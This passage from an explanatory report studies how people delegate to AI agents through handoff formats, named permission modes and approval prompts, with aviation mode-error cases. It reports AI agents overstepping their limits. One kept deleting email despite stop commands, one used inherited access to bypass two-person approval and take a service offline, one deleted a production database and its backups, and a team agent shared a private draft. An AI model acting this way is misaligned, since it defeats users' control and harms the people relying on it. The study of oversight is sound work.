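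The other 739 tasks tested whether the receiver continued correctly, for example by keeping to a plan the user had chosen or by not repeating an address change. Structured state raised the average score of five models on these tasks but lowered Kimi K2's from 82.8 to 79.5. The share of tasks in which a model met every requirement rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for all six.

Only GPT-5.4 also received prose summaries, again at the same length:

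| What GPT-5.4 received | Requirements met on average (%) | Tasks with every requirement met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prose summary | 87.3 | 42.8 |
| Recent transcript | 89.7 | 44.7 |
| Structured state | 92.8 | 52.1 |
| Full history (longer) | 94.5 | 57.9 |

Passing on a prose summary worked slightly worse than passing on the end of the transcript. Some summaries had been cut off to fit, and for some tasks the structured version had benefited from extra information about the required output. In the 429 tasks without either problem, structured state still beat summaries by 3 points. The full history did better than structured state for all six models, so the previous agent should pass it on too if it fits.

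The evidence for an advantage is weaker in continuing work than in finding code. When Li and colleagues also required the order status in one field of the receiver's output to match, the gain in fully correct tasks became a loss for every model except GPT-5.4. Most of these losses could be due to chance, but they show how much the result depends on what counts as correct. The continuation tasks were also synthetic, and in those about unfinished file work, the receiver could not edit any files and was scored only on a progress report.

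### Combining a log with a person's notes

When a person hands work to someone else, the log of that work and the person's own account may disagree. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, collected 13 pairs of logs and written reports. Each participant played a game set in a building loosely modeled on a hospital floor, fetching medicine and carrying messages for five patients. After ten minutes they had to stop and write a report for a successor. The game logged movements and deliveries but not conversations, and neither the log nor the report was complete.

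Their system turns both sources into short facts, such as "Lily is in Room 1", and records where each came from. It marks contradictions and removes facts that later events have made obsolete. A language model then writes the report. The researchers estimated how much searching each report would save a successor and how much wasted searching its errors would cause, in units based on the layout of the game.

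With GPT-4.1 mini, the structured reports had a median error cost of 45.7. When the same model summarized both sources directly, the median was 180, higher than the 135.7 for the participants' own reports. The structured and direct summaries would have saved a similar amount of searching. Reports based only on the log had a median error cost of zero but would have saved less searching, since the log could not show what patients had asked for. Most of the remaining errors in the structured reports came from participants misremembering things that the log couldn't correct.

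With a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, direct summaries were about as accurate as the structured ones and saved slightly more searching. The structured version still lets someone check where a fact came from and which contradictions the system found, although the finished reports did not show this information. There were only 13 cases and no successor continued the game, so nobody knows whether any of these reports would have helped a person finish the work.

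About 35 percent of the clauses in participants' reports gave advice or general knowledge rather than facts about the current state or comments about the report itself. One example was that a successor should focus on one patient at a time. The structured system had no place for most of this material, and the scoring gave no credit for it. Bishop and colleagues suggest keeping such advice in a separate, clearly labeled section.

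### What structure keeps and what it drops

A structured handoff keeps the kinds of information it has fields for. This works well for blockers, completed actions and file locations, which can be hard to find in a long transcript or vague in a summary. Like I-PASS, it also reminds the sender to include them. It works less well for hunches, the reasons behind a decision and problems its designers didn't foresee.

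Suppose the records agent hands over 82 pairs it could not decide on. The structured part should state that nobody may delete any of these records yet (stop status), that each pair needs a decision (prerequisite), that the database owner or her deputy makes it (authority), and that both records in each pair stay in the table until then (fallback). Writing only "82 pairs still need review" would mention the problem but not clearly forbid deleting the records.

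Below this, the agent or a colleague could add a note in ordinary language: "Many of these customers seem to share an email address with their accountant, so check the phone numbers first." A standard form probably won't have a field for this, but the note could save the owner an hour. Whoever writes it should state whether anyone has checked the claim, because the next agent might otherwise treat it as a rule.

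The receiver may not act on a handoff even when it is complete. In two of 114 runs that Li and colleagues examined, the receiver repeated an address change even though the structured state recorded that the change had already been made. Repeating an address change is usually harmless, but deleting the wrong record is not, so the database should also refuse to delete any of the 82 pairs until the owner decides.

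## Do people delegate better when the agent's mode is explicit?

Even an agent that follows its protocol perfectly helps a team only if people delegate well, which means giving it the work it does well and keeping the rest. Suppose the database owner sorts the 412 suspected pairs into four batches, and the agent is right 99 percent of the time about exact matches, 95 percent about customers who have moved, 70 percent about families, and 50 percent about people with home and business accounts. If the team requires 90 percent accuracy to delegate without an approval step, it should hand over the first two batches and keep the others.

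Teams that hand over all four batches and teams that hand over none both get two of these decisions right. So delegating more doesn't show that people are delegating better, and neither does a higher score on a trust questionnaire. Researchers need to know how good the agent is at each part of the work and what people did with that part, but few studies measure both.

### Checking the plan or checking each action

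*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the experiment that comes closest to comparing modes. Its 248 participants used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now outdated. It wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as buying currency. One group accepted the plan and the actions unchanged. A second group could approve, correct or replace each action, a third could edit the plan, and a fourth could do both. Three of the agent's original plans were correct and three had faults.

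| Task (original plan) | Agent alone | Person checks actions | Person edits plan | Person does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency transactions (faulty) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card repayment (faulty) | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking (faulty) | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm changes (correct) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flight booking (correct) | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
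| Trip to Japan (correct) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The percentages are the share of final results that were correct. The averages do not differ significantly, but the results for some individual tasks do. In the currency task, the plan combined a purchase and a sale in one step, so the agent always left one of them out. People who could edit the plan could split the step, but most didn't notice the problem. The alarm plan needed no changes, and editing made the results worse. The trip plan was also fine, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that broke the user's conditions, and people could correct this only while checking its actions. A mode with one point of review therefore protects people only from errors they can see at that point.

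Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. In the two groups that could not edit plans, 79 to 97 percent trusted each faulty plan, and 81 to 97 percent trusted each correct one. Trust is calibrated, as He and colleagues define it, when someone trusts a correct plan or distrusts a faulty one. Anyone who trusted all six plans would score 50 percent, and these two groups averaged 51 and 50 percent. The faulty plans looked plausible because they were neatly organized and covered most of what the user had asked for. This measure is a little harsh, because the agent usually repaid the credit card correctly despite the fault in its plan. But at least 80 percent trusted the currency plan, which never worked without editing.

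Being able to edit the plan or check the actions did not significantly change people's overall trust in the agent, but it made the work more demanding and people less confident.

He and colleagues did vary part of the protocol, who reviews what and when. However, each person worked alone under one arrangement, without named modes to choose from or explain to a colleague. Participants also had to use the agent for every task, so the results show how well people supervise an agent under different rules, but not whether they would choose the right tasks for it.

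### What people choose to hand over

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) recorded whether people delegated tasks to an AI assistant or did the tasks themselves. They gave 73 students 16 tasks in a program for managing a website, such as creating a post or deleting a user. One group had only the usual menus and forms. A second could also ask the assistant to do the work, and a third had the same assistant but was told to rely on it as much as possible.

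Students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task, the same as for lookup tasks, even though deletions are the hardest of these tasks to undo. The average was 0.35 for creation tasks and 0.25 for update tasks, and the differences were not significant. Individual habits mattered much more, accounting for about half of the variation in how often students used the assistant. Telling students to rely on the assistant raised use only modestly. Students in that group clicked 5.7 times per task, compared with 10 in the group without an assistant, but they were not significantly faster.

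The number of messages is a poor measure of how well people delegate, because someone who asks to see a user's details before having the assistant delete that user sends more messages than someone who doesn't. The deletions were also part of an assigned exercise, so students had less reason to worry about them than the owner of a real database would. Dizon and colleagues varied the interface and one instruction to the user, not the rules the assistant followed. Their result still matters for testing a protocol, because a good protocol might lead cautious people to delegate more and eager people to delegate less, leaving the average unchanged even though both groups had improved.

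People distinguished more sharply between tasks when Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked them afterwards what they had wanted. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can work with files and send messages, for five tasks. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. When the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor, trust averaged 3.10 and the wish to be asked first averaged 4.65. For the other four tasks, average trust ranged from 3.80 to 3.95, and the average wish to be asked first from 2.40 to 2.85.

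All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, although most thought the text was adequate or good. One had told the agent to send it but still expected to review it before it went out. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that people are unhappy because the agent did something they would not have authorized, even if it did it well. In a milder case from the planning task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without telling them.

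High stakes alone do not explain the students' reaction to the email. A graded assignment also had high stakes, but the students were much more relaxed about letting the agent pick out the final version because they could check the file before submitting it. The email went to another person and could not be recalled, and the study cannot separate the effects of these two properties. Deleting a customer record is also irreversible, but the customer may not notice for months, so it is unclear how strongly people would want to approve the deletion.

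This study varied the task but not the agent's rules. No group used a mode whose name or definition warned that the agent would send messages without asking, so we don't know whether a warning would have prevented the regret. The students also gave their ratings after seeing what the agent did. People may not discover where they want an approval step until it is missing, which is a good reason to rehearse a protocol with test data.

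*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey about agents that respondents had only read about. Each of the 289 American adults surveyed judged nine of 45 scenarios. They were more willing to automate communication and travel than health care or professional work. In their written answers, they often wanted the agent to do much of the task while a person kept some oversight or the final say.

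People were most willing to delegate communication, yet the students were most unhappy about an email. Both can be true because someone may want an agent to write a message but still want to send it themselves. A single rating of willingness to delegate doesn't capture this difference, whereas a mode such as "draft only" makes it explicit. The survey varied the scenario but not the protocol, and people's stated preferences may differ from what they do when they are busy.

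### Experience with one task affects the next

A person who has seen an agent do one job well may expect too much of it in another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, with 240 people and 7,200 decisions. Participants did three tasks in varying order, with ten rounds of each. In each round, they either answered a question themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30 percent of the time about grammar, 60 percent about travel plans and 90 percent about pictures.

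Participants carried part of their estimate from one task to the next. If one person ended a task with an estimate 10 points higher than another's, their first estimate for the next task was about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational response, which seems too strict, since results from one task can be some evidence of what the same system can do on another. In this experiment, though, that evidence was misleading. An owner who has watched an agent write excellent emails could similarly wrongly assume that it handles duplicates well.

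People also learned slowly within a task. The researchers compared each change in a person's estimate with the change that Bayes' rule would require:

change = (*f* − *m*) / (*n* + *t*).

Here *f* is 1 if the AI's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, *m* is the estimate that Bayes' rule gives before that answer, and *t* is the number of answers seen so far, including that one. How firmly the person held their initial view is measured by *n*, the number of earlier answers that view is treated as resting on. For example, someone might expect the AI to be right 60 percent of the time, with an *n* of 4. If the first answer is wrong, their estimate should fall by 0.6/5, or 12 points, to 48 percent. Participants moved only about half as far as the rule required, which here would leave them at 54 percent.

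People delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate, and less when they were confident in their own ability. People who trusted automation more in general also gave higher initial estimates of the AI's accuracy, by about 8 points for each additional point on a five-point trust scale.

The experiment varied the task and the AI's accuracy but did not let participants delegate with an approval step. Named modes could reduce or increase this carry-over between tasks. A mode for one job, such as "exact matches only", might remind the owner that a good record applies only to that job. A general label such as "delete with approval" might make an unfamiliar task feel like one the agent has already mastered.

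### A proactive agent among unspoken rules

In these experiments, people worked alone on tasks that researchers had chosen. Real teams also have unwritten rules. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that joined more than 20 teams at a large technology company over five months. The agent, called "Team Agent", could take part in group chats, comment on documents, schedule meetings and file bug reports unprompted. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

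The agent often broke rules that a colleague would have known or guessed. It treated old notes as current. In one team, it left a batch of comments about supposed contradictions between documents, which many developers had to spend time on the next morning. It tagged a vice president in 16 bug reports. When someone mentioned an unfinished poster in the chat, the agent posted a link to it, because it had access to the file and did not know the author wanted to keep it private. The poster's author also noticed that colleagues stopped answering requests for help once the agent had replied, even when its reply didn't help.

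A written protocol could prevent some of this. For example, it could specify who receives bug reports and forbid the agent from sharing a draft without the author's permission. But one participant said that even engineers could not always tell what they should share outside a small group, so the team would still need a rule for unclear cases and someone to ask.

In two other incidents, people had stated rules but could not see them. The settings allowed the agent to send private messages only to people on a list that each team controlled, but one participant did not know about this rule and did not remember anyone on the team agreeing to such messages. Another participant said she had asked the agent to respond less often. It agreed, but she could not tell where it had stored the change or whether it would last.

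Some teams responded by limiting the agent to low-stakes work inside their own chat, much as they would with a new employee. Several interviewees thought an agent should earn the right to act on its own initiative. Other teams moved sensitive conversations to chats without the agent. The agent was also useful at times. It found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and a technical lead then approved the document.

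Qadri and colleagues conclude that such teams need explicit protocols and that each team should negotiate its own, but their study did not introduce or compare any protocols. They chose interviewees with a wide range of opinions, so the interviews show what can go wrong but not how often.

*Out of sync* (2026) comes closer to varying a mode within teams. Seventeen student teams worked with an agent in five weekly sessions. In nine teams the agent challenged quick agreement, and in eight it supported the group by encouraging quieter members and pointing out overlooked contributions. Students rated the supportive agent as less helpful in every session, but they called it a teammate more often. Teams with the supportive agent also rated their collaboration lower than the other teams did at the start and higher at the end, so a single-session trial would have been misleading. The study varied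 what the agent did, not how clearly it explained its role, and ratings of helpfulness and collaboration do not show whether teams gave the agent the right work.

### How approval changes with experience

Usage data cover many more people, although the most detailed figures, which Anthropic analyzed in a February 2026 publication, come from only one coding agent, its own Claude Code. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent work without approving its actions in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people who had used it for about 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 percent, according to Blockchain News. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

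Experienced users may therefore have changed how they supervise the agent rather than stopped supervising it. Users who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong, which those who approve every action have little need to do. But people who stay with a product for 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with it from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the Anthropic analysis, adds that the default settings at the time required approval for each action. Part of the trend may reflect people changing a setting they had never wanted.

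People's responses also depend on what the agent asks them to approve. Users approve 97 percent of requests for single actions but reject 39 percent of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Part of the gap is probably because users approve single actions out of habit. A plan also shows how the agent has understood an unclear instruction, so people have more to object to. The figures do not measure whether users reject the right plans, and in the experiment by He and colleagues, editing often made good plans worse.

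Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks. At business customers that have adopted auto mode, the people who use it submit about 25 percent more code changes. This does not show that they delegate better, because they may have been more productive before they chose auto mode, and submitting more changes does not necessarily mean submitting better ones.

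Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring the quality of delegation. It used AI models to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it. The agent took about 5 actions per instruction from novices and 12 per instruction from experts. By the strictest measure, which required evidence such as passing tests, the success rate was 15 percent for novices and 28 to 33 percent for people with at least intermediate knowledge of the subject.

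People who understand the work may be able to hand over more of it and still get better results. But the models judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a smooth session could have made its user look more expert. The analysis compared levels of expertise, not permission modes. If its finding is right, a well-designed protocol might help someone who knows the customers much more than someone who doesn't.

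### The missing experiment

There is no direct evidence yet that explicit modes help people delegate better. None of these studies compares a shared, named protocol with free-form interaction for the same agent and the same task. In the experiments that tested review rules, people worked alone, and the field study of teams had no comparison group.

Such an experiment could use the customer-records task, with teams of three and three groups of teams:

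1. Free-form: the team tells the agent in ordinary language what to do and when to check back.
2. Permissions only: the owner can also require approval or block deletions with switches in the settings, and the software enforces her choice. Her colleagues cannot see the switches.
3. Named modes: the same permissions come as "plan only", "delete with approval" and "delete alone". Everyone gets a one-page definition and a message whenever the mode changes.

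Comparing the second group with the first would show what enforcement adds, and comparing the third with the second would show what names and shared definitions add. All teams would need the same amount of practice. Otherwise the experiment would repeat the problem with I-PASS, where nobody could separate the effect of the mnemonic from the effect of the training.

Each team would receive batches of different kinds of pairs and decide whether to do each batch by hand, delegate it with approval or delegate it outright. The researchers would first run the agent many times on each kind of batch to measure how often it is right. If they paid teams according to the hours in the earlier calculation, the best choice would be to work by hand when the agent is right less than about 70 percent of the time, delegate outright when it is right more than about 98.6 percent of the time, and require approval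 in between.

The main measure would be the share of batches for which a team made the best choice, with too much and too little delegation counted separately. The researchers could also stop the work midway and ask each member what the agent may do next. Some batches should contain cases that the definitions do not cover. Halfway through, one member of each team should swap with a member of another team. If names and definitions help strangers work together, the third group should recover fastest from the swap.

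The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose the share of best choices has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between teams, and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups at the usual 5 percent significance level. They would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20/10)², or 63 teams per group. Three groups would require 189 teams and 567 people, more than twice as many as in the study by He and colleagues. If the third group did no better than the second, companies could rely on enforced permissions and spend less time teaching people the names.

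## When do named modes mislead people?

Teaching people the names of an agent's modes helps only if they also know which mode is active. Suppose the database owner believes the agent is in "plan only" mode. She reads its list of 412 suspected pairs and writes "looks good, go ahead", meaning it should finish the plan. But a colleague has switched the agent to "delete with approval", so it treats her message as approval and deletes the records.

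Psychologists call this a mode error. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe it as carrying out an intention in a way that suits one mode when the device is in another. It can only happen if the person has lost track of the mode and the same action has different effects in different modes. Early research looked at word processors, which did nothing until someone pressed a key. More automated systems act by themselves, so people can also go wrong by failing to step in.

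### Pilots who lost track of the automation

Sarter and Woods studied how airline pilots work with the flight management system, a computer that can fly most of a route by itself. They collected pilots' accounts of surprises, watched others learn to fly highly automated aircraft, and had 20 pilots fly a simulated mission. When the pilots had to abort a takeoff during the simulation, 13 did not realize that the autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust automatically, was in control, so they did not disconnect it. Only four managed the automation completely correctly, and one of them said he was following standard procedure rather than acting on an understanding of what the system was doing.

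Some pilots could describe the modes correctly afterwards but had not used this knowledge during the takeoff. A team that passes a quiz on its agent's modes may still make mode errors. Other pilots entered a new target for the flight path, did not activate a mode to reach it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Sarter and Woods contrast the aircraft with a human crew member, who would understand that a new target is an instruction. People may be even more likely to expect this understanding from an AI agent, since they write to it in ordinary language. The researchers designed the mission to expose such problems, so its results are not error rates for normal flights.

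### The last 90 seconds of Asiana flight 214

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 flown by the South Korean airline Asiana hit a seawall in front of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) summarizes its investigation in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, and Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* reproduces the investigation's timings.

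1. At 11:26:25 the plane was too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying apparently selected a mode called "flight level change speed", which steers toward the altitude set on the control panel. The crew had already set this to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The plane was at about 1,500 feet, so the system began to climb.
2. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. At 11:26:33 the autothrottle responded by switching itself to a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control the speed.
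3. The display in front of each pilot showed the change to HOLD. None of the three crew members in the cockpit recalled seeing it.
4. At 11:27:15 the plane passed 500 feet at 137 knots, exactly the intended speed. But the engines were still at idle and the speed was falling.
5. At about 11:27:43, with the speed below 114 knots, the instructor pilot pushed the levers forward. The autothrottle had been in HOLD for 70 seconds, and the plane could no longer climb away.

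*Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) describes a flight in which the pilot at the controls believed that the autothrottle was "always working" and would maintain the speed he had selected. Leaving the thrust levers at idle would have been much less dangerous if he had been right. He also hadn't announced his mode changes, which made them harder for the others to check.

According to Informa Markets, a fully disconnected autothrottle would "wake up" and add thrust if the plane became too slow, but one in HOLD mode would not. Few people seem to have known this. FlightGlobal reports that a test pilot from the US aviation regulator, flying a Boeing 787 with a similar system, had not understood the feature either. Pilots also had an informal way to restore automatic speed control, which was to switch off both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance. NTSB's *Operational Factors*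 notes that the crew never had both off at the same time.

Mode confusion was only one cause. The investigators also blamed the crew for managing the descent badly, monitoring the airspeed poorly and abandoning the landing too late, and they thought fatigue had contributed.

*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, says mode problems arise when people misidentify the current mode, don't understand how it behaves, or can't predict what the system will do next. A brighter HOLD label would have helped only with misidentification, because a pilot who saw the label and thought it meant "holding the speed" would still have waited for the engines to respond.

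### Why a shared agent's mode is easy to mistake

Many modes make errors more likely because people must know what each one does and when to use it. Sarter and Woods counted at least five ways to make an automated aircraft change altitude, and found that less experienced pilots tended to use a single method even where another would have worked better. Three AI agents with five modes each have 125 possible combinations of modes, and a colleague who joins the migration on Wednesday is unlikely to keep track of them all. The simplest remedy is to have fewer modes.

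Systems that switch modes by themselves are harder to follow. A flight management system may switch when the plane reaches a preset altitude, or to prevent an unsafe maneuver. If the records agent switches from "delete alone" to "plan only" after a database error at 6 p.m., the people preparing the migration may still expect the duplicates to be gone by morning.

People can easily miss a mode switch when the signal for it is weak. In one cockpit, pilots used the same display to enter a vertical speed, such as 2,500 feet per minute, or an angle of descent, such as 2.5 degrees. The two entries looked almost alike, so the pilot had to check a separate indication of the mode. An AI agent may write in the same friendly tone whether or not it can delete records, and its mode may be visible only to the person who started the session.

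The same action can also have different effects at different times. Before a 1990 crash at Bangalore, according to Sarter and Woods, the pilot selected a lower altitude while the plane was within 200 feet of its previous target. This put the plane into a descent mode with the engines at idle, and the crew noticed only 10 seconds before impact.

Saved permissions in Claude Code can have a similar effect. A user can save a rule that lets the agent run any Python command without asking. According to Anthropic, auto mode ignores such broad rules so that these commands still reach the AI reviewer, but the rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Someone who switches to Manual to be more careful could therefore let the agent run Python without a prompt or a review. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell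 commands, and many of these rules were very broad.

Modes may also mislead people when several of them can control the same system. Sarter and Woods warn that users lose track of the mode more easily if others can change it without everyone's consent. In 2017 this contributed to a collision between the US destroyer *John S. McCain* and a tanker. The ship's steering was in a backup mode that, according to the NTSB, allowed an "unintentional, unilateral transfer" of control to another station. The helmsman thought the steering had failed, but the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* states that it was available throughout. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* explains that the normal mode would have required two people to complete the transfer.

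Several sailors on watch had also come from a ship with "significantly different" steering controls, according to Singapore's investigation (Shephard Media, *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*). People who move between teams with different agents could likewise bring the wrong expectations with them. For the records agent, the team could require both the person giving up control and the person taking it over to confirm the change.

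### When approval becomes a habit

An approval step can fail even if everyone knows which mode the agent is in. When an agent asks for approval often and almost every request is harmless, people learn to accept requests without reading them, and they then accept a harmful one just as quickly.

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an Anthropic figure from earlier in 2026 that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the later figure, as we saw, was 97 percent. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if only 3 in 100 requests deserve a refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent. A better test of carelessness is to plant a request that people should refuse and see whether they approve it.

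In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test of how often people refuse dangerous commands at permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6 percent), while auto mode's AI reviewer blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89 percent).

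The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the AI reviewer let through, so using both checks would have raised the catch rate from the reviewer's 89.0 percent to just 89.6 percent.

Early in a session, testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands, compared with about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that people stop reading as they get used to approving. But even early on, they approved about five in six, so fatigue during the session explains only part of the problem. They may have already had the habit of approving without reading, or not understood the commands. People might also take more care with their own projects than in a test environment. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

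In the earlier calculation, the owner's review lowered the required trust only if she caught more than about 11 percent of wrong runs. The testers' average catch rate would barely exceed that threshold, and their rate after 50 prompts would fall below it. An owner who reads one list a week may do much better than someone who answers prompts all day.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the planted command, because an AI model graded the harm and the people who chose auto mode may have differed in other ways.

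Replacing most prompts with an AI reviewer therefore has the best evidence of any remedy, at least for plainly dangerous commands. In a separate test with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An AI reviewer is also less useful when the instruction itself is unclear.

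A sandbox can also make many prompts unnecessary, but each new capability needs configuring, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. People can save their attention for decisions that affect others. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his coding but switches back to an interactive mode when the agent reviews colleagues' code. This seems sensible, but it is one person's untested practice, and it fails if he forgets to switch.

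A team could also measure its own reviewer's attention by adding ten pairs of clearly different customers to the owner's list. The software would block their deletion whatever she answers. If she approves eight of the pairs, the team should not count on her review to catch the agent's mistakes.

### What 695 reported incidents have in common

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, looked for patterns in past failures. They started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, incidents tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They kept 695 after excluding 135 that did not involve an agent, 52 without an actual failure, and 68 in which the failure did not arise between an agent and the people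 using or encountering it.

Wang and colleagues sorted these incidents into twelve "failure modes", meaning kinds of failure rather than agent settings. An incident may fall under more than one. "Low autonomy" means a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and "high autonomy" means the agent took the lead.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
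| Unclear role | People don't know that it is an AI or in what role it acts | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information comes from or who checked it | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | People can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | People can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | It goes beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 170 | 91 |
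| Undetected failure | Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | People see the problem but have no chance to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention or handoff | An attempt to stop it or take over does not work | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | People can't undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Behavioral drift | Its behavior moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
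| Overextended authority | Old permissions carry over into new activities | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on it for support or judgment | 49 | 5 |

These counts don't show how often the agents fail because nobody knows how often people used them without a reported incident. Ten incidents would be a much higher rate for a product with a thousand users than for one with a hundred million. The collections also probably overrepresent severe cases, consumer products and English-language news, and they miss failures that nobody noticed.

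The search also missed some recorded incidents. When the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had not selected, they found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230 in total, or roughly a quarter of all eligible incidents. None of the 23 required a new category.

All twelve failures appeared at both levels of autonomy, but often in different forms. In one low-autonomy case, a student asked an image tool for a more professional portrait, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. In a high-autonomy case, a journalist asked an agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Both systems went beyond the request, but the agent also spent the user's money. A mode that allowed the agent only to report prices would have prevented the purchase.

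The result is partly due to the method. Wang and colleagues developed their categories from a set of incidents, 65 percent of which involved systems with low autonomy. Many involved chatbots or voice assistants rather than agents that carry out long tasks. They acknowledge that a set with more autonomous agents might have produced different categories. Their high-autonomy group also combines agents whose plans a person approves with agents that only report afterwards. This difference matters a great deal for permanent deletions.

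The incidents also suggest that people have few controls between letting an agent run and switching it off. When a design tool from the software company Figma kept reproducing Apple's weather app, Figma disabled the whole feature. A researcher at Meta repeatedly told an agent to stop deleting her email, but it continued until she reached her computer and ended the program. It had permanently deleted more than 200 messages by then.

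Some agents skipped approval steps, and some systems had no approval step for the action that did the damage. At Amazon, a coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It took a service offline for about 13 hours. A mode called "two-person approval" would have misled people there, because the software did not enforce that rule for the agent.

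### What should a mode display show?

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, propose fourteen design rules for systems in which people and machines work together. Their rule on modes is that a display should show the current mode, how the system works in it, what its goals are, and under what conditions it will switch to another. The mode should always be visible, and users should get clear notice of a change. For the records agent, everyone working on the migration might see:

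- Mode: delete with approval.
- Goal: remove approved duplicates by Thursday noon.
- Now: waiting for the database owner. No records deleted.
- Next: delete the records on the list if she approves it.
- Switches to "plan only": if the database reports an error or the deadline passes.

This covers all three difficulties that the NASA paper identifies. It would also have prevented the misunderstanding about "go ahead" if the owner had read the display. Sarter and Woods suggest signaling changes through sound or touch when people's eyes are busy, and keeping a visible history of what the automation has done. Messages to the whole team could serve a similar purpose for an agent, unless the agent sends so many that people mute it.

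Sarter and Woods also discuss software that checks with the user before carrying out an action. Without information about what the user intends, it will question almost every action. An AI agent could limit these checks to irreversible steps and ask the owner, "Should I finish the plan or delete these 412 records now?"

Jalaeian and colleagues based their rules on a review of 120 articles and revised them after feedback from two groups of practitioners, eight in the first and thirteen in the second. The practitioners used the rules to evaluate existing designs but did not measure whether the rules reduced users' mode errors. Jalaeian and colleagues say the rules still need empirical evaluation.

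Of the twelve failures, a good display would most directly address limited visibility. It could also help with unclear roles and with boundary violations caused by people misunderstanding what they have allowed. If it listed current permissions and their expiry dates, the team would be more likely to notice overextended authority. But when an agent acts faster than anyone can read, people need a delay before the action as well as a notice. In one of the incidents, an agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

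A display can't enforce a limit, make a stop command work or restore a deleted record. Two of the other rules address some of these gaps. One requires that users be able to take full control of the system. The other requires the display to help them notice when the system is wrong about the situation, even if the system hasn't detected the error. The mode on the owner's screen could be accurate while the plumber's business account is on the list for deletion. She would be more likely to notice if the list showed recent orders under both of his accounts. Neither rule helps much with habitual approval, since an owner who clicks "yes" without reading the list probably won't read the mode either.

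## What does a fixed protocol cost in flexibility?

Even a protocol that everyone understands and follows can require the wrong action when something unforeseen happens. Suppose the database owner approves a list of 400 pairs on Wednesday evening and boards a flight that lands at 2 p.m. on Thursday. Overnight, the online shop adds new orders to 30 of the records the agent is about to delete. The protocol requires the agent to delete the approved records before the migration at noon. If the agent obeys, 30 customers lose their orders.

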